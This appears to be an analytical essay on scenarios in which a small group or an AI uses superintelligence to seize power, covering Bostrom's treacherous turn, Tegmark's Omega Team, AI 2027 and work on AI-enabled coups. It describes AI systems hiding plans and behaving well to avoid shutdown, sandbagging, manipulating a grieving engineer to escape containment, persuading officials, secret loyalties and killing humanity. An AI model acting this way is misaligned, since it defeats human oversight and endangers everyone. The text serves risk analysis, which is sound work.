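# Scenarios in which a small group uses superintelligence to take power, and what they are worth as risk analysis

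## What these scenarios are and the ideas they rest on

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) is a story set in 2027 and 2028. The head of America's leading AI company has the company's AI retrain its successors so that they secretly serve him. A few months later, a government committee takes charge of the systems without knowing whom they obey, and he ends up ruling from behind an elected president. Kastner published the story with the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed accounts of where AI may lead.

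The story belongs to a genre, part fiction and part risk analysis, that has grown since the 2010s. In these scenarios, a company, a head of government or an AI gains control of a country or of the world. Most of the writers are researchers, and few expect events to follow their plot, but they have other reasons to write. Kastner closes with proposals, including tamper-proof oversight of everyone who works at an AI company. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) wanted *AI 2027*, the best-known example, to be concrete enough that people could check years later who had been right. They also found that describing a whole scenario made them notice questions they had missed.

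In 2026 the same team described the future it would prefer in *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China make a verified deal that delays superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds) until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the team argues that a slower pace would reduce several dangers, including the concentration of AI power in a few companies and countries.

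### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A program that beats everyone only at chess, or even only at mathematics, does not qualify. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the word standard with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

In these scenarios, "superintelligence" means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. AI developers typically use the word this way, though their definitions differ a little, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. In the United States, the term is now also an official name for AI of any strength. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", though Giella found some agencies still using "AI" in December.

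Most of these scenarios reach superintelligence by a route that the British mathematician I. J. Good described in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The abstract begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
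2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

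The first three steps are close to true by definition. The fourth also requires that each improvement not make the next so much harder that the process stalls. In a calculation in *AI 2027*, automated researchers make progress 100 times as fast as people would, and ordinary research would have run into diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years. The machines would reach the same limits in roughly 18 to 37 days. The explosion would end within weeks but still leave its owner years ahead of anyone who did not have one, so a scenario about seizing power does not need rapid progress to continue beyond that initial burst.

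Good's starting point is also stricter than necessary, because an AI only has to be useful at AI research to speed it up, not better than people at everything. The physicist Max Tegmark built a story on this idea, *The Last Invention of Man* (Nautilus, 2017), about the Omega Team, a secret group inside a company. The Omegas' AI starts out slightly worse than they are at programming AI systems but makes up for it with speed. The term "intelligence explosion" is now used more loosely to mean rapid growth in AI ability once AI systems do the work of improving AI.

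As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so it already helps improve AI. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, and so is a lead that would let one group overpower everyone else.

Good's proviso about docility corresponds to what researchers now call alignment, which means getting an AI to have the goals its developers intend. Alignment is still the weak point in his argument. Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", which is Good's fourth step carried out without limits. The proviso has another gap, which matters more for scenarios in which people seize power. It refers to "us", but an aligned AI does what its developers intend, and they may intend something that nearly everyone else would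 hate.

### A lead large enough to rule

Bostrom's book also supplied the term "decisive strategic advantage". *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) quotes its definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". Whether a lead is decisive depends on what it allows the leader to do, and its length in months is a poor guide to that. Kastner's fictional company is only three to six months ahead of its American rivals. In most industries, a lead of that length would bring a quarter or two of good results, but in the middle of an intelligence explosion it could bring a much larger advantage.

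*A Model of Pathways* treats gaining such an advantage and using it to cause a catastrophe as separate steps, and assumes that an AI that only holds the advantage has not yet caused a catastrophe. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a review of competing schools of thought, describes the worry that the people who control a superintelligence could subvert any existing political or military authority, in what it calls a "snap coup", and would be too powerful for ordinary checks and balances to restrain.

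If somebody uses the advantage to the full, the result may be a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton can head off any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controls the major features of its territory, such as taxation. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone adopted and enforced. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, and saw attractions in the idea because a singleton could end arms races. The drawback is that if a singleton goes bad, nothing outside can correct it and nobody can emigrate, whereas a bad state's neighbours may overtake or invade it and some of its people can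 leave.

Since a singleton may be benign, people who worry about tyranny need a narrower term. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* sets three conditions: AI lets one actor or a small group acquire power, that power severely disempowers a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A very rich AI company meets at most the first condition. Stead and Hobbs also note that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. That suggests who could get a lead, but it is far from showing that anyone has a decisive one.

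### Who ends up in control

The accounts lead to three different outcomes. In an AI takeover, an AI system gains control of society for its own ends, against human wishes. In an AI-enabled coup, a person or small group uses advanced AI to seize power illegitimately. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in work, government and culture, without anyone seizing power. A 2025 paper of that name by Jan Kulveit and colleagues describes this third outcome.

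*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most thorough treatment of scenarios in which people use AI to seize power. It argues that these coups have nearly the same structure as AI takeovers. Both begin when humanity develops superhuman AI. In a takeover, a misaligned, power-seeking AI seizes power for itself, whereas in a coup the AI seizes power for the small group that controls it. Most of the methods are the same, and so are many of the defences, such as auditing AI systems for hidden goals and monitoring what they do inside the company that built them.

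A coup differs from an AI takeover in that it succeeds only if the AI obeys the plotters, whereas a takeover requires that alignment has failed. Better alignment techniques could therefore make a takeover less likely but a coup easier, unless somebody also settles whom the AI may obey and for what. A would-be dictator would also have to rely on the AI's loyalty without being able to verify it. The AI Futures Project points out that an AI that loyally helps a company head take power would look basically identical from the outside to one that uses him and later discards him.

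Gradual disempowerment differs from a coup in that nobody directs it, so there is nobody to catch. Speed does not separate the two, because people can also seize power slowly. The Omega Team takes years over its conquest and works largely through elections, yet a handful of people run it from start to finish. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilian control over AI-dependent states might fail, notes that democracies today erode more often through leaders who steadily enlarge their own powers than through classic coups.

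### Scenarios, forecasts and other kinds of claim

People now use "AI scenario" loosely for works that make quite different claims. Separating them is useful because evidence that refutes one kind may not refute another.

A forecast states how likely something is, or when it will happen. Good made one alongside his argument about machines designing machines. He judged it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* reprints the passage). The forecast was wrong, but this does not refute the argument, which never depended on the date.

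Forecasts given as percentages are harder to test, because a single outcome cannot refute them. Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of a company head using AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming there is no AI takeover. To get the overall chance, a reader has to multiply by the chance that no AI takeover happens. Someone who thinks AI takeover is as likely as not would get 1% to 10%. Only a long run of similar forecasts can show whether events a person gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, and nobody has a long run of forecasts about world dictatorship.

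A scenario is a concrete account of one possible course of events, not necessarily the most likely one. Kastner describes the company-head story as "one plausible story among a few that seem roughly equally likely". The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* offers five core scenarios with two endings each, varying how fast AI improves and how many actors control it. Most of those endings will not happen, but that does not make them flawed. A scenario is flawed when one of its steps could not occur, or when its characters behave in ways that nobody in their position would.

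*AI 2027* falls awkwardly between a forecast and a story. Its stated goal is "predictive accuracy", though the team also calls it one of many possible futures. The team thought 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) to arrive, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought progress that year could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story. It seems fair to judge the work both as a forecast and as a story, and to expect different results.

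A threat model is a structured account of who could cause a harm, by what route, and under which conditions. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use AI systems internally, sketches one in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted, unsupervised access to the company's next system and begin using it to consolidate power. The model rests on the claim that this route is open, so a critic can rebut it by finding a step that some existing check would block. A threat model can also be right about its own route but miss the one somebody eventually takes, which is a worse failure because nobody expects that route. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly argues that concentrated power is not by itself a catastrophe, so a proposed pathway must at least explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

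In a thought experiment, readers accept some premises to see what follows, or what people would think of the result. Tegmark's story is mostly a thought experiment, and he ends it by asking readers whether anything remotely like it could occur and whether they would want it to. No company has behaved like the Omegas, but that doesn't matter for this purpose. The experiment misleads if its conclusion depends on an assumption readers didn't notice they had accepted, for instance that dozens of people can keep a secret of that size for years.

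In a wargame, or tabletop exercise, people play governments, companies and sometimes AI systems, and take turns making moves. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 of these exercises. They give evidence about how people might choose under pressure, which a lone writer can easily get wrong. The evidence is poor if the players don't think like the officials they represent, or if the rules determine the result in advance.

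### The main accounts

The plot of these scenarios appeared first in fiction. Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines might eventually supplant humans as the dominant species, long before theorists began seriously forecasting AI, which Hipple's *Encounters with Emergent Deities* dates to the mid-twentieth century. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, an American defence computer in charge of nuclear missiles joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and dictates terms to humanity. Later accounts replace the missiles with money, software and persuasion, and those from 2025 on more often put a person in charge.

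| Account | Year | Who takes power | Route | Offered as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, *Colossus* | 1966 | A defence computer | Control of nuclear missiles | Fiction |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | 2014 | A superintelligent AI | Hidden preparation, then open action | Analysis |
| Tegmark, in Nautilus | 2017 | A secret team inside a company | Business, media and elections | Fiction, as a thought experiment |
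| Kulveit and colleagues, *Gradual Disempowerment* | 2025 | Nobody in particular | AI replaces people throughout society | Analysis |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | Misaligned AIs in one ending, an oversight committee in the other | An intelligence explosion during a race with China | Forecast in story form |
| Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, *AI-Enabled Coups* | 2025 | Company leaders, heads of state or military officials | Loyal AI workforces, secret loyalties, exclusive access | Analysis, with a short story |
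| *AI Behind Closed Doors* | 2025 | An executive and a few researchers | Privileged access to an unreleased system | Analysis |
| Kastner | 2025 | The head of an AI company | AIs secretly loyal to one man | Scenario |

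## Two early accounts: Bostrom's phases and Tegmark's Omega Team

Bostrom's takeover scenario takes up a few pages of *Superintelligence* and names no company, place or date. Tegmark (2017) tells a more detailed story in *Life 3.0*, specifying a launch hour and a price per cartoon. Bostrom's AI acts for itself, while Tegmark's is used by a group of people. Comparing the two accounts helps to separate the difficulties of having a superintelligence from those of running a conspiracy.

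### Bostrom's four phases

Katja Grace's notes for an online reading group, *Superintelligence 8*, set out the scenario in order:

1. Researchers build a "seed" AI, one that can work on improving itself. It relies on its programmers at first, then does more and more of the work alone.
2. The AI becomes the main source of its own improvements, and an intelligence explosion follows. By the end it is superintelligent and may have acquired every useful ability it lacked.
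3. The AI makes a long-term plan and hides it. It behaves well so that nobody shuts it down, and escapes if its makers have confined it.
4. The AI no longer needs to hide. It carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset so that they cannot resist.

Bostrom calls an AI's switch from good behaviour to open hostility the "treacherous turn". If he is right that this could happen, a weak AI's good behaviour is poor evidence of how a stronger one will behave.

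He also lists six abilities that would matter in a takeover and calls them superpowers. An AI has one of them only if it substantially outdoes the rest of civilisation combined in that ability.

- Intelligence amplification, for improving itself
- Strategizing, for reaching distant goals against clever opponents
- Social manipulation, for recruiting human helpers and talking its keepers into releasing it
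- Hacking, for stealing money and computing power and for escaping
- Technology research, for weapons and surveillance
- Economic productivity, for earning money that buys influence

An AI that starts with only intelligence amplification can use it to develop the abilities it lacks. For example, a system that is very good at programming but bad at dealing with people would soon improve its social skills.

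The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review Grace quotes, doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a similarly large gain in power. He pointed out that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared without giving any animal such dominance. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, but Davis wondered whether an elephant and a mouse was a better comparison. Bostrom's list partly avoids this objection, because an AI that out-earns and out-hacks the rest of the world is powerful by definition. But Bostrom still has to show that an AI could become that capable, and for this he relies heavily on the comparison between humans and other animals, which Davis disputes.

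Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with no intellectual equal and no effective safeguards in its way would probably rearrange the Earth's resources to suit its goals, whatever methods it used. His argument therefore survives if a critic shows that one particular method wouldn't work. But leaving the methods open also makes the scenario hard to use. A company trying to catch an AI in the third phase would need to know roughly how long the phase lasts and what an observer might see, and the four phases are too general to provide this information.

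People who had such power might not use it. As Bostrom notes, the United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to rule the world. Most people won't stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and conspirators also have to worry about each other. Suppose a hundred people are in a position to seize power, and sixty of them exclude the other forty. Nothing then stops thirty-five of the sixty from excluding the other twenty-five, or twenty of the thirty-five from excluding the other fifteen. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to leave the existing rules alone. A single AI doesn't face this problem, and a group with a very capable AI faces less of it than earlier plotters did, because it needs fewer members.

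Bostrom also expected a large technological lead to make a takeover easier. In his mildest example, the leading power gets other countries to disarm through a superbly designed propaganda campaign for global unity. He wasn't sure anyone could raise a convincing moral objection if the aim was to benefit everybody. Three years later, Tegmark wrote a similar story.

### The Omegas' first weekend

In the text Nautilus printed, the Omegas' colleagues think of them as dreamers who are decades from success, an image the Omegas cultivate. Their chief executive chose them for idealism as well as talent, and they believe, as many physicists on the Manhattan Project did, that somebody worse will succeed first if they don't. Their AI, Prometheus, has poor social skills and many other gaps because they have concentrated on making it good at programming AI systems.

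The Omega Team starts Prometheus at nine on a Friday morning, having told their families that they are on a company retreat. Prometheus finishes its first redesign of itself by ten. The fifth version, at two in the afternoon, astonishes the team, and by nightfall they are ready to use Prometheus to make money.

The Omegas begin with piecework on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, such as transcribing recordings or labelling pictures. Prometheus can do about half the types of task acceptably. It writes a small program for each of these, which the Omegas run on computers rented from Amazon, through thousands of accounts opened under invented names. They earn more than two dollars from the marketplace for every dollar they spend on Amazon's computers. Customers pay after about eight hours, and the Omegas spend the money on more computing.

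Doubling every eight hours means growing by about 9% an hour, or eightfold a day. The story doesn't give the starting sum, but $18,000 on Friday evening would be enough to produce the daily profit it describes. Six doublings would turn that into about $1.15 million by Sunday evening, with about $1 million of it earned in the last 24 hours.

Thirty days at that rate would bring 90 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 10^27. A single dollar would pass the world's annual output, roughly $100 trillion, on the sixteenth day. In Tegmark's story, the growth stops long before then, because the site has a limited supply of tasks and the Omegas can't earn more than about $1 million a day without drawing attention. That comes to $30 million a month, which makes a good business but isn't enough to gain world power. The size of the market limits how rich they get, and faster growth would only bring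 them to that limit sooner.

The scenario also requires that nobody at Amazon notice what the team is doing. Amazon sells the team its computing and runs the marketplace where it earns money, so the company's records cover both the spending and the income.

### Cartoons, then factories

The Omegas decide against computer games as their next product after a security specialist objects, although they had expected games to double their money every day. They don't know what goals Prometheus may develop as it rewrites itself, so they keep it in a room with no internet connection and run its programs only inside a "virtual machine", a simulated computer with almost nothing attached. A transcription program, for example, receives one sound file and returns one text file, and then the system wipes its memory. Games can't run this way because they need full use of the player's computer. The same problem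 rules out most other software, a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

So the Omegas start a media company. They think films are safe to release, and animation avoids questions about who the actors are. They watch Prometheus's first film on Sunday night and open their website the following Friday, with episodes at 49 cents each. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month and passes $100 million a day after three months.

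That is a tenfold rise in two months, or one doubling about every eighteen days. Episodes now cost almost nothing to make, so the company is limited by how many people watch and how much free time they have. At 49 cents each, it must sell about 200 million episodes to take in $100 million. If a typical customer buys two 45-minute episodes in an evening, the company needs 100 million customers every day, which is a lot for a three-month-old business but not absurd with billions of people online.

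The cover story is that the programmes come from independent producers in places such as Yakutsk, where few journalists will go to check. Real screenwriters serve as a front, and when people speculate that the company has a powerful AI, a disinformation campaign mostly suppresses the speculation. Competitors would be harder to put off than journalists. A studio losing its audience to a newcomer with dozens of new series would readily send someone to Yakutsk, who would find only marketing and administrative staff in the offices.

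The profits pay for data centres, which the team owns through shell companies, and then for research. Since the Omegas won't let Prometheus control robots, it has to work through people. It writes research reports for scientists and engineers at several sites, who believe the reports come from colleagues elsewhere. It also estimates how long they will need to understand each idea and build each tool, and plans the work in the quickest order. Within two years the team has the best computer hardware in the world and keeps it for Prometheus. Apparently unrelated firms sell other inventions, including a Finnish solar panel, a South Korean battery and a German wire that superconducts at room temperature. Another firm, in California, tests a cancer drug.

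Prometheus can reduce the number of experiments, but people still have to learn the methods and build the factories, and a drug trial still has to wait for the patients. Two years is very fast for all this, but it is long enough for people to share what they have noticed. One of the scientists might telephone the supposed author of a report. Patent applications generally name an inventor, and many people would want to meet the inventors of the most valuable technology on Earth. Tegmark credits "a crack team of lawyers" with hiding the common ownership of the firms. Those lawyers would have to know a good deal about it themselves, so people outside the Omegas would already know part of the secret.

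### News, elections and a world government

Within a year of the launch, the Omegas add free news channels, run at a loss. They pay reporters well and cover local affairs that other broadcasters can't afford to. In a divided country, they set up or buy a channel for each side. Their aim at first is to win trust. Where there is censorship, they comply for the time being, and Prometheus recommends which politicians to flatter and whom to bribe.

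After about two years, the team begins using the channels to persuade. Coverage of old enemies grows milder, and popular dramas include likeable characters from the rival country. Free online courses, tailored to each student, lead into sequences of videos. Each video shifts the viewer's opinions a little and makes the next one more tempting.

Commentators notice a political programme with seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, cuts to government social services, military spending cuts, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. They miss its purpose, which is to weaken everyone who already holds power. The policies from tax cuts to open borders shrink the state. Companies then take over the services that governments have given up, and more democracy gives the owners of the most trusted media more say in who governs.

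Most voters welcome the changes. The firms hire many of the people whose employers they have ruined to work in schools, care homes and other local projects. Tegmark says the team can afford this because the poorest half of humanity had earned only about 4% of the world's income, so a modest share of the profits would win them over. If world income is about $100 trillion, 4% is $4 trillion. At its three-month rate, the media company takes in less than $40 billion a year, or about a hundredth of what it would cost to double the incomes of the poorest half. The share is modest only for a group that already owns a large part of the world economy, so the team can't win landslides this way until its technology firms have grown.

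Parties that embrace the slogans then win elections in country after country, with candidates Prometheus has selected. The firms pool their projects in a charity, the Humanitarian Alliance, whose budget eventually far exceeds those of all governments combined. It gradually takes over their functions and becomes a world government in all but name. Orchestrated coups or mass uprisings remove the dictators who refuse to be bought.

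Even a superintelligence has to wait for elections, and in the meantime rival parties, newspaper owners, ruined industrialists and intelligence agencies all have strong reasons to find out who is behind the movement. In Tegmark's story they resist ineffectively, "almost as if they had fallen into a well-planned trap". Readers can check the arithmetic of the cartoon business, but for the political part they have to accept that Prometheus is better at politics than all its opponents together. In Bostrom's terms, the story assumes two superpowers, strategizing and social manipulation, without giving much reason to think that any AI would have them to that degree.

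### A police state, a raid and an escape

In chapter 4 of the book, Tegmark returns to the story to find holes in it and change the ending. He first supposes that the chief executive secretly had the aims of Hitler or Stalin all along. In this version, Prometheus reads every message and tracks every phone. Everybody has to wear a "security bracelet" that transmits their position and conversations, punishes small offences with electric shocks and injects a lethal poison if the wearer tries to remove it. With the bracelets, the state could kill an entire group of people without relying on human police, who may refuse such an order. Tegmark thinks it would be virtually impossible to overthrow such a state.

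A chief executive like this could also skip the elections. He could release a deadly disease that is slow to show symptoms, then announce that the only cure is to put on the bracelet.

The story could end in the police state with almost no change to its earlier part. The team founds the same companies and wins the same elections, and until the end its members may know no more than the public about what their leader wants. For anyone worried about AI-enabled coups, this matters more than the bracelets, because even sincere idealists in a group are no evidence of what its leader intends.

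In another variation, armed federal agents burst into the building, arrest the Omegas and take Prometheus for the government. The agents might instead be working for a foreign state or a competitor. Tegmark concedes that even in 2017 it would have been hard to hide such a large project from state surveillance. He spends only a paragraph on this, but it threatens the whole plot, which depends on years of concealment.

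In Tegmark's next version of the story, Prometheus takes control from the Omegas, who have given it the goal of helping humanity flourish as fast as possible. He compares its position to that of the last adult on Earth, locked in a cell by a group of five-year-olds and told to help them. The adult may share their goal completely and still want to get out, because the children keep interfering.

Prometheus chooses Steve, a junior member of the team whose wife has recently died. During a night shift, it shows him a simulation of her, built from her videos and writing. The simulation asks him to bring in her old laptop, and he does so the next night. The laptop has had no security updates since her death, and Prometheus breaks into it. When Steve takes it home, the hidden software reaches the internet through a neighbour's wireless network. Tegmark also suggests other escape routes, including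 a film file that exploits a fault in old video players, although the team had chosen films because it thought they were safe.

Once free, Prometheus follows much the same plan, but much faster. It starts by hacking, the one ability on Bostrom's list that the Omegas had hardly used. It also sells games and builds robots, which the Omegas had been afraid to do, and simulates most of the colleagues whom its human spokespeople meet on video calls. Tegmark considers an escape highly likely, since an ordinary reader can spot several of the security flaws.

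*Life 3.0* thus treats human takeover and AI takeover together, though later writers usually list them separately. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for instance, lists human takeover "by whoever controls superintelligence" and AI takeover as separate challenges. In Tegmark's story, one careless night shift is enough to turn a human takeover into an AI takeover. The precautions against this also slow the Omegas down, so a rival team that cared less about safety could overtake them and would be more likely to lose control of its AI.

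### The story's purpose and its age

Tegmark wrote that the scenarios mainly show how clueless people are about what will and won't happen. He chose fast and dramatic ones but didn't claim they were the most likely. He argued that if people can't convince themselves that such events are extremely unlikely, they should understand them well enough to take precautions. He closed by asking whether readers would want such a future, which fits his view that the people who build AI can still influence what follows.

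Impett, who reviewed the book for New Left Review, called its approach a technofuturist version of Pascal's wager, the argument that a small chance of an enormous outcome is reason enough to act. The comparison is partly fair, because writers can always think of another disaster that nobody can rule out, and a story as vivid as this one may seem likelier than it is. But Tegmark asks for understanding and precautions, a much smaller commitment than staking everything on the outcome.

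Impett also complained that the book contains more about the structure of the Milky Way than about how machine-learning systems work or their role in global capitalism, and that Tegmark dismisses the engineer's practical difficulties. The second complaint is only half right, because Tegmark does explain what an intelligence explosion within days would require. Better software must be able to draw on plenty of existing computing power, because new hardware takes months or years. Human-level work by the AI must also cost less than human wages, since at $1 million an hour it would be cheaper to keep the programmers. But he doesn't show that a real team would meet these conditions.

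Impett also objected that many AI researchers would question whether a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter without touching anything in it. That objection is weaker now, because the models that write most of the leading laboratories' code learned largely from text and images. The complaint about capitalism has held up better, and it applies to the plot as well as the book. The owners of the Omegas' company never appear, though real investors would take an interest in a secret project earning $100 million a day. The company's chief financial officer is mentioned only as someone the team would rather not ask for money.

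The premise that one group leads alone looks weakest in 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models at or near the front, and the best downloadable Chinese models are only some months behind. Tegmark saw that if other companies could also do the piecework, its price would fall to almost nothing. Anyone who wants a recording transcribed in 2026 can give it to an AI directly. The Omegas' other quick profits also depend on a monopoly. The economist Robin Hanson had doubted the premise from the start, arguing in *Fund UberTool?* that bursts of mutually improving tools usually run out quickly.

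The Omegas' plan also depends on the public not expecting much of AI. More than a billion people now use it, and if an unknown company released dozens of polished cartoon series in a month, viewers would suspect AI first. The sealed room is also out of date, because companies now sell models as agents that use websites and run software. A team plotting a takeover would not have to turn its AI's work into cartoons before letting it out of the building, and an AI trying to escape would start with far more access than Prometheus had.

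Secrecy is still possible on a smaller scale. The leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they have released. A modern Omega Team's company would probably be telling investors that it was close to building a very powerful AI, so the team would only need to hide how good its newest model was and what a few people were doing with it.

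## A committee or a company head takes control: AI 2027 and its sequel

The fictional company in *AI 2027* keeps a similar secret. From January 2027 it reserves its best models for internal use, and the public first hears about the most capable one in October, when an insider leaks a memo to the New York Times. By then officials in Washington have followed the project for months, whereas Tegmark's Omegas never had to deal with a government that knew what they had built. Once a government is involved, the plot depends on whose orders the AI follows.

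### How the team wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the AI 2027 project. His team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting from the present and asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again, many times. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text in a livelier style, and more than 100 people gave feedback before the team published it in April 2025.

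The AI Futures Project first finished the ending in which humanity dies out. The team hadn't aimed for that ending, but their guesses led there. They also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, so they wrote a second ending, in which a small group of people ends up in control. The project's *Footnotes* describe this as the harder job, since the team had to get to a good result from a difficult situation. The second ending doesn't have the same standing as the first, because it is the best outcome the team could reach when they were looking for one.

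Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thinks it is valuable to work through specific hypotheses even when any one of them is unlikely. For instance, the story specifies the type of contract under which the Pentagon hires the company, but the team wasn't at all confident about that detail and chose it only to be concrete. It would be a mistake to count such details against the story or to treat them as findings.

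### The months before the vote

OpenBrain, the fictional company, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals in late 2025. It concentrates on AI that can do AI research, so that each model helps build the next. The team measures the effect by comparing how fast algorithms improve with how fast they would improve if people worked without AI.

| Model | Date in the story | Speed of algorithmic progress |
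|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | 1.5 times |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 times |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4 times |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | About 50 times |

In AI 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are running at about 50 times human thinking speed by September. Together they do as much thinking as 15 million researchers, but progress is only 50 times faster because there isn't enough computing power to run all the experiments. China steals Agent-2 in February, and its leading company, DeepCent, is only two months behind in the autumn. Anyone who argues for caution has to explain why it is worth losing that lead.

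Agent-4 is misaligned. It likes succeeding at tasks and advancing research, and it treats the Spec, OpenBrain's written rules for its behaviour, as an annoying constraint. The safety researchers find signs of this but no proof. For example, adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment work, as if they had been holding back.

After the leak, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, which must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. It votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other. Two changed votes would reverse either result, so power in this story is already concentrated in a few people well before anyone rules the world.

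### The race ending

If the committee continues, Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. By December 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it works through existing institutions instead. It gives officials better advice than anyone else can, trades favours and gets more responsibility each time it does well. In mid-2028 it still needs permission for major decisions but almost always gets it.

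The team avoided giving Agent-5 magical powers of persuasion. It thinks the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because many officials already believe the AI is trustworthy and are worried about China. That makes this part of the plot more plausible than Tegmark's elections, which depended on an AI that could outwit every opponent at once.

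Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, both misaligned, encourage an arms race and then negotiate an end to it. Both countries agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed system called Consensus-1. It serves the AIs that designed it, though the public believes it serves both nations. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain cuts off the memory that copies of Agent-4 share, brings in outside researchers and questions the copies separately. The copies contradict one another, which gives the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is less capable and still misaligned, but it reasons in English, so people can read what it is planning. The researchers use what they learn from it to build Safer-2, which is aligned, and then use each trusted model to help check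 the next. Safer-4 is superintelligent by April 2028.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, praised the scenario but rejected this ending. Its response, *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), calls the race ending the only realistic path and finds "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in this one. The AI 2027 team partly agrees, since it also calls its technical assumptions for this ending optimistic. If those assumptions are wrong, the committee only appears to be in control.

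OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down. To restore it, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AI projects of OpenBrain's five closest American rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The heads of the rival companies accept this in return for a place in the project. The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President.

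Some of these people fantasise about taking over the world, though they wouldn't put it that way even to themselves. An executive tells himself that he has to act before the President makes the AIs personally loyal, and the President thinks that nobody voted for the executive. Nobody acts on these thoughts, partly because some of the people who could are decent and others fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. A secret loyalty would also be hard to hide, since researchers can now read the AI's reasoning.

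The committee then writes down who may give orders:

- Any change to the Spec needs the approval of the full committee.
- Orders that the committee has formally approved outrank orders from individual members.
- The AIs should not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.
- Every member, with their staff and AI assistants, can read the records of all the other members' conversations with the AI.

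These are sensible rules for a group whose members distrust each other. They protect people outside the committee only indirectly, by making it harder for one member to plot alone. If all the members agreed on something the public would hate, the rules wouldn't stop them.

The committee decides how fair the 2028 presidential election will be, and by the standards of this story it is mostly fair. Both major parties get the same access to the committee's AI. Some members support this on principle, and others because a colleague might expose them if they refused. When voters ask who controls the AIs, the Vice President mentions a committee of experts and says that Congress would be too slow. Meanwhile, the government has released a smaller version of Safer-4 with secret instructions to improve how people feel about AI. The Vice President was trailing badly in March but wins easily in November.

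AI 2027 describes ordinary life in 2028 in nearly the same words in both of its endings. People lose their jobs but are happy to be replaced, the economy grows extraordinarily fast, and politicians become unusually generous. A citizen could not tell whether the transition was being managed by a misaligned AI, as in one ending, or by an aligned AI that answers to the committee, as in the other.

### Who rules afterwards

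An appendix titled "So who rules the future?" addresses a question the story leaves open. The committee holds the real power but mostly leaves democratic politics alone, and the team doesn't think that can last. Eventually people will realise how much power comes from controlling the AIs and demand it back. The committee must then give up that power or use the AIs to end democracy, perhaps after some members have purged others. If it chose to keep power, it could probably do so indefinitely.

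The case for a peaceful handover depends on disagreement within the committee. If some members plot against democracy, others can go to the press or to Congress. Congress could do little against AIs that were already running the government, industry and the armed forces, but as long as the committee is split, nobody can use them for one side alone. Control might then pass to Congress and eventually to the public. Bostrom's point about conspirators who keep excluding one another supports this case, since a member who expects to be excluded next has good reason to call in Congress first.

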